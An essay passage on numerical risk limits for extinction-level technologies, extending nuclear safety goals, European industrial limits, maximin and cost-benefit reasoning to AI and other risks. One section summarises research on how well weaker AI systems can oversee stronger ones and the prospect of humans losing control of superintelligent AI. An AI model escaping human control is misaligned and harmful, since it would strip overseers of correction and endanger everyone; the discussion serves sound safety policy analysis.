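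The nuclear industry has the longest experience with numerical limits on unlikely disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes their origins in a 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. In 1973, staff at its predecessor agency suggested keeping the chance of a serious accident below one in a million per reactor per year. Three years later, an advisory committee on reactor safety proposed the same number for accidents about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

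In 1986 the NRC adopted goals based on risks to individuals, under which a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the average neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death. Americans' yearly risk of dying in an accident is around 5 in 10,000, so the limit is about 1 in 2 million a year. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk* explains that engineers assess such risks by analysing the likelihood and consequences of system failures, fires and other serious events.

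A limit on each person's risk suits a reactor, because only people living fairly near it face much danger. It suits extinction poorly, because allowing everyone alive to face a risk of 1 in 2 million a year would mean an expected harm of 4,100 deaths, or $41 billion, every year.

### Extending a limit to eight billion deaths

Other limits become stricter as the possible death toll rises. In 1980 the same advisory committee proposed counting an accident that causes N early deaths as N^1.2 deaths. An accident that kills 1,000 people then counts as about 4,000 separate deaths. The committee's upper limit was 2 of these weighted deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, slightly more than a large reactor generates in a year. For extinction:

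8.2 billion^1.2 ≈ 788 billion weighted deaths

2 ÷ 788 billion ≈ 1 in 394 billion

If extinction were the only accident a reactor could cause, the limit would allow a 1 in 394 billion chance of it each year. The weighting makes extinction 96 times as bad as the same number of separate deaths. Applying it to the value of a one-in-a-million extinction risk would raise that value from $82 billion to almost $8 trillion.

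British and Dutch risk limits for industrial sites imply different limits for extinction. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Dutch guidance long set the limit at 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more, so each tenfold rise in deaths cut the permitted chance a hundredfold. The table extends both limits to extinction, continuing the Dutch pattern and assuming that the British limit falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in deaths.

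| Limit | Chance of extinction allowed each year | Expected harm at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| NRC goal for individuals | 1 in 2 million | $41 billion |
| US advisory committee, upper limit | 1 in 394 billion | $208,000 |
| British limit, extended | 1 in 820 billion | $100,000 |
| US advisory committee, goal | 1 in 2 trillion | $42,000 |
| Dutch limit, extended | 1 in 67 billion trillion | A ten-thousandth of a cent |

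Nobody designed these limits for extinction, and the Dutch result shows that they can have strange consequences when applied to it. The Dutch limit would forbid an experiment that saved a life if the expected loss from its extinction risk exceeded a fraction of a cent.

Even the less extreme limits would be almost impossible to enforce. The Brookhaven panel's most favourable bound on the particle collider's risk, 1 in 500 billion a year, would meet the committee's upper limit, but all the panel's other bounds would exceed it. The reactor committee doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that a large-scale fuel melt was much less likely than 1 in 10,000 a year, because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures were too hard to rule out. It therefore set a separate limit on the chance that a melt would release radiation outside the plant. For most technologies that could cause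 extinction, a limit of 1 in 394 billion is effectively a ban, because no developer could prove that the technology met it.

Because small risks add up, a limit on the risk from each project must take into account the number of projects. If the limit for a serious accident were one in a million a year for each reactor, 400 reactors would be allowed a combined chance of about 1 in 2,500 a year.

### Compton's three in a million

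Arthur Compton reportedly set a limit of three in a million for the first atomic test. That is looser than the limit the reactor committee proposed in 1976 for an accident the size of an airliner crash, though the committee's limit applied to each reactor every year and Compton's applied to a single decision.

There is little evidence that Compton used the number. It comes from an article that Pearl Buck published in 1959, 14 years after the test. Compton's own memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), describes a different standard, under which nobody should make the bombs unless the physicists firmly concluded that the bombs could not ignite the air or the sea. A Los Alamos report from 1946 argues that heated air would always lose energy as radiation faster than nuclear reactions could replace it. Hans Bethe later commented that Compton had probably invented the figure, which fits this account. The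 decision seems to have rested on the physics rather than on a calculated probability.

The story nevertheless inspired the physicist Max Tegmark and three students at MIT to propose in 2025 that AI developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans will lose control of a superintelligent AI. Tegmark told *The Guardian* that companies should calculate a percentage rather than rely on their own confidence, and hoped that agreement between several companies would create the political will for international safety rules. The newspaper gave Compton's own figure as one in three million, a ninth of the figure in Buck's article, which would reduce the expected harm from $246 billion to $27 billion.

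Tegmark put the constant for AI at about 90%. The group's paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, used four games to test how well weaker AI systems could control stronger ones. With a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate skill, the weaker system succeeded 52% of the time in a debating game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the others. These results are a reason to doubt one method of control, but they are far from an estimate of what would happen in the real world. Losing control of an AI system also might not kill everyone. If it did, a 90% chance of losing control would mean $73,800 trillion of expected harm.

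Letting AI developers calculate their own risk has a precedent in nuclear licensing. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes an option the NRC approved in March 2026 that lets reactor companies propose their own risk measures and targets. But nuclear engineers have decades of operating experience, and even they had no method for calculating the overall risk of a standard reactor until 1975. Before that, regulators assumed severe accidents would happen and required enough protection to contain them. AI developers are closer to that earlier stage. If they published their estimates, outsiders could check the assumptions, but a regulator would be unwise to treat a company's own estimate as proof that it had met a limit.

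### Choosing the least bad worst case

A regulator who doesn't trust any probability might follow the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under stronger versions, the developer must prove that a technology is safe. An October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute takes this approach. It sets no numerical limit and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

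Maximin, a more exact rule, is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) explains it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows how likely the shooting is, the second option seems wise.

Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for situations in which people know what might happen but can't assign probabilities to it. Some economists deny that it exists, arguing that every choice reveals how likely the chooser thinks each outcome is. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strange noises. Those choices may reveal the dogs' beliefs, but that isn't a good reason to trust those beliefs.

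People who use maximin still have to consider benefits. The philosopher John Rawls thought it made most sense when probabilities were unreliable, the risky option could end in something unacceptable, and the chooser cared little about gains beyond what the safe option guaranteed. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. AI arguably meets all these conditions except the one about gains. Sunstein thinks eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety.

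Sunstein therefore relaxes the condition about gains. He finds maximin most attractive when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and avoiding the worst case doesn't cost too much. He imagines a technology that could bring in $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, which is a poor decision if society can easily absorb the loss. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), he called the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation.

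A regulator who can give at least a range of probabilities may not need maximin. Suppose the chance that a project causes extinction is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100,000. The expected harm is then between $820 million and $820 billion. A project worth $500 million fails a cost-benefit test at every probability in the range, and one worth $1 trillion passes at every probability. For a project worth an amount in between, the result depends on the true probability. Estimates of the extinction risk from AI run from zero to 20%, so an AI project would have to be worth more than $16,400 trillion to pass throughout the range, and hardly any could.

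Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when catastrophe is a genuine possibility, nobody knows its probability, and waiting to learn more would be unwise. But he warns against applying maximin to every such danger. A society facing 1,000 possible catastrophes could spend everything it had on the first few and have nothing left for smaller but more likely disasters.

### When doing without is also dangerous

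Maximin also depends on one option being safe. If a new technology might cause extinction but might also prevent it, going ahead and holding back have the same worst case, so they rank equally under maximin.

In his Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh notes that economic growth has helped pay for better detection of asteroids and supervolcanoes. He cites a 2026 model by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which new technology can increase the danger directly but also provides more resources for protection.

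An expected-value calculation can compare these effects. Toby Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 3% over the next century. Suppose advanced AI would cut that by a tenth, or 0.3 percentage points, through faster vaccines and better detection. If AI itself added a risk of 0.1 points, developing it would lower the total risk by 0.2 points. That reduction would be worth $164 trillion if every disaster meant extinction. But Ord puts the risk from AI at 10%, and the same benefit would be far too small to justify that. Leigh also describes research suggesting that AI could make biological weapons easier to develop, which might make pandemics more likely.

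A possible benefit of this kind is a weaker argument against delaying AI than against banning it permanently. If AI could remove a pandemic risk of 0.3 percentage points spread evenly over a century, waiting five years would add 0.015 points of risk. The delay would be worthwhile if five years of safety research lowered the risk from AI by more than that.

### Keeping the figure as a check

Calculating expected harm is still useful when there is a limit, mainly because it shows what the limit costs. Suppose a government refuses an experiment worth $1 billion because its chance of causing extinction is 1 in 100 billion, above the reactor committee's limit of 1 in 394 billion. The expected death toll is 0.082, so the government gives up about $12 billion for each expected death it prevents. Even if extinction counts as 96 times worse than the same number of separate deaths, the government gives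 up $127 million per weighted death. A limit can also be too lax. The NRC's individual goal would permit $41 billion of expected harm a year, whether or not the activity did any good. Leigh argues more broadly that cost-benefit analysis is harder to apply under Knightian uncertainty but remains a disciplined way to account for the size of the loss.

The 1980 reactor proposal combined the two approaches. Operators would have to keep the risk below the upper limits, then reduce it further as long as each improvement cost less than $1 million per cancer death prevented or $5 million per weighted early death prevented. This is a version of the "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) principle, which the NRC has long applied to radiation.

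In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping ALARA. According to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), the industry had long complained that complying was expensive, slow and uncertain. The physicist Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety advocate, objected that the change would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save companies money.

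The industry's complaint is stronger for extinction. Probability estimates can differ by a factor of thousands, so a developer who wants a looser limit can choose a low one and claim that the limit fails a cost-benefit test, while a critic can choose a high one and demand endless precautions. A fixed limit on something measurable, such as computing power, at least keeps people from repeating this argument for every project. It also protects people who never agreed to the risk, however large the benefits to others.

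But a fixed limit can make everything below it seem harmless. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the NRC considered relying entirely on pass-or-fail limits for radiation doses but rejected the idea because the evidence doesn't show that any dose is completely safe. It kept its assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, even while proposing to drop ALARA. Expected harm likewise rises in proportion to the probability of extinction, so ignoring every probability below a threshold would be like declaring small doses safe. An activity just inside a one-in-a-million limit would still carry almost $82 billion of expected harm, so a regulator would have good reason to require a $1 billion precaution that halved the risk.
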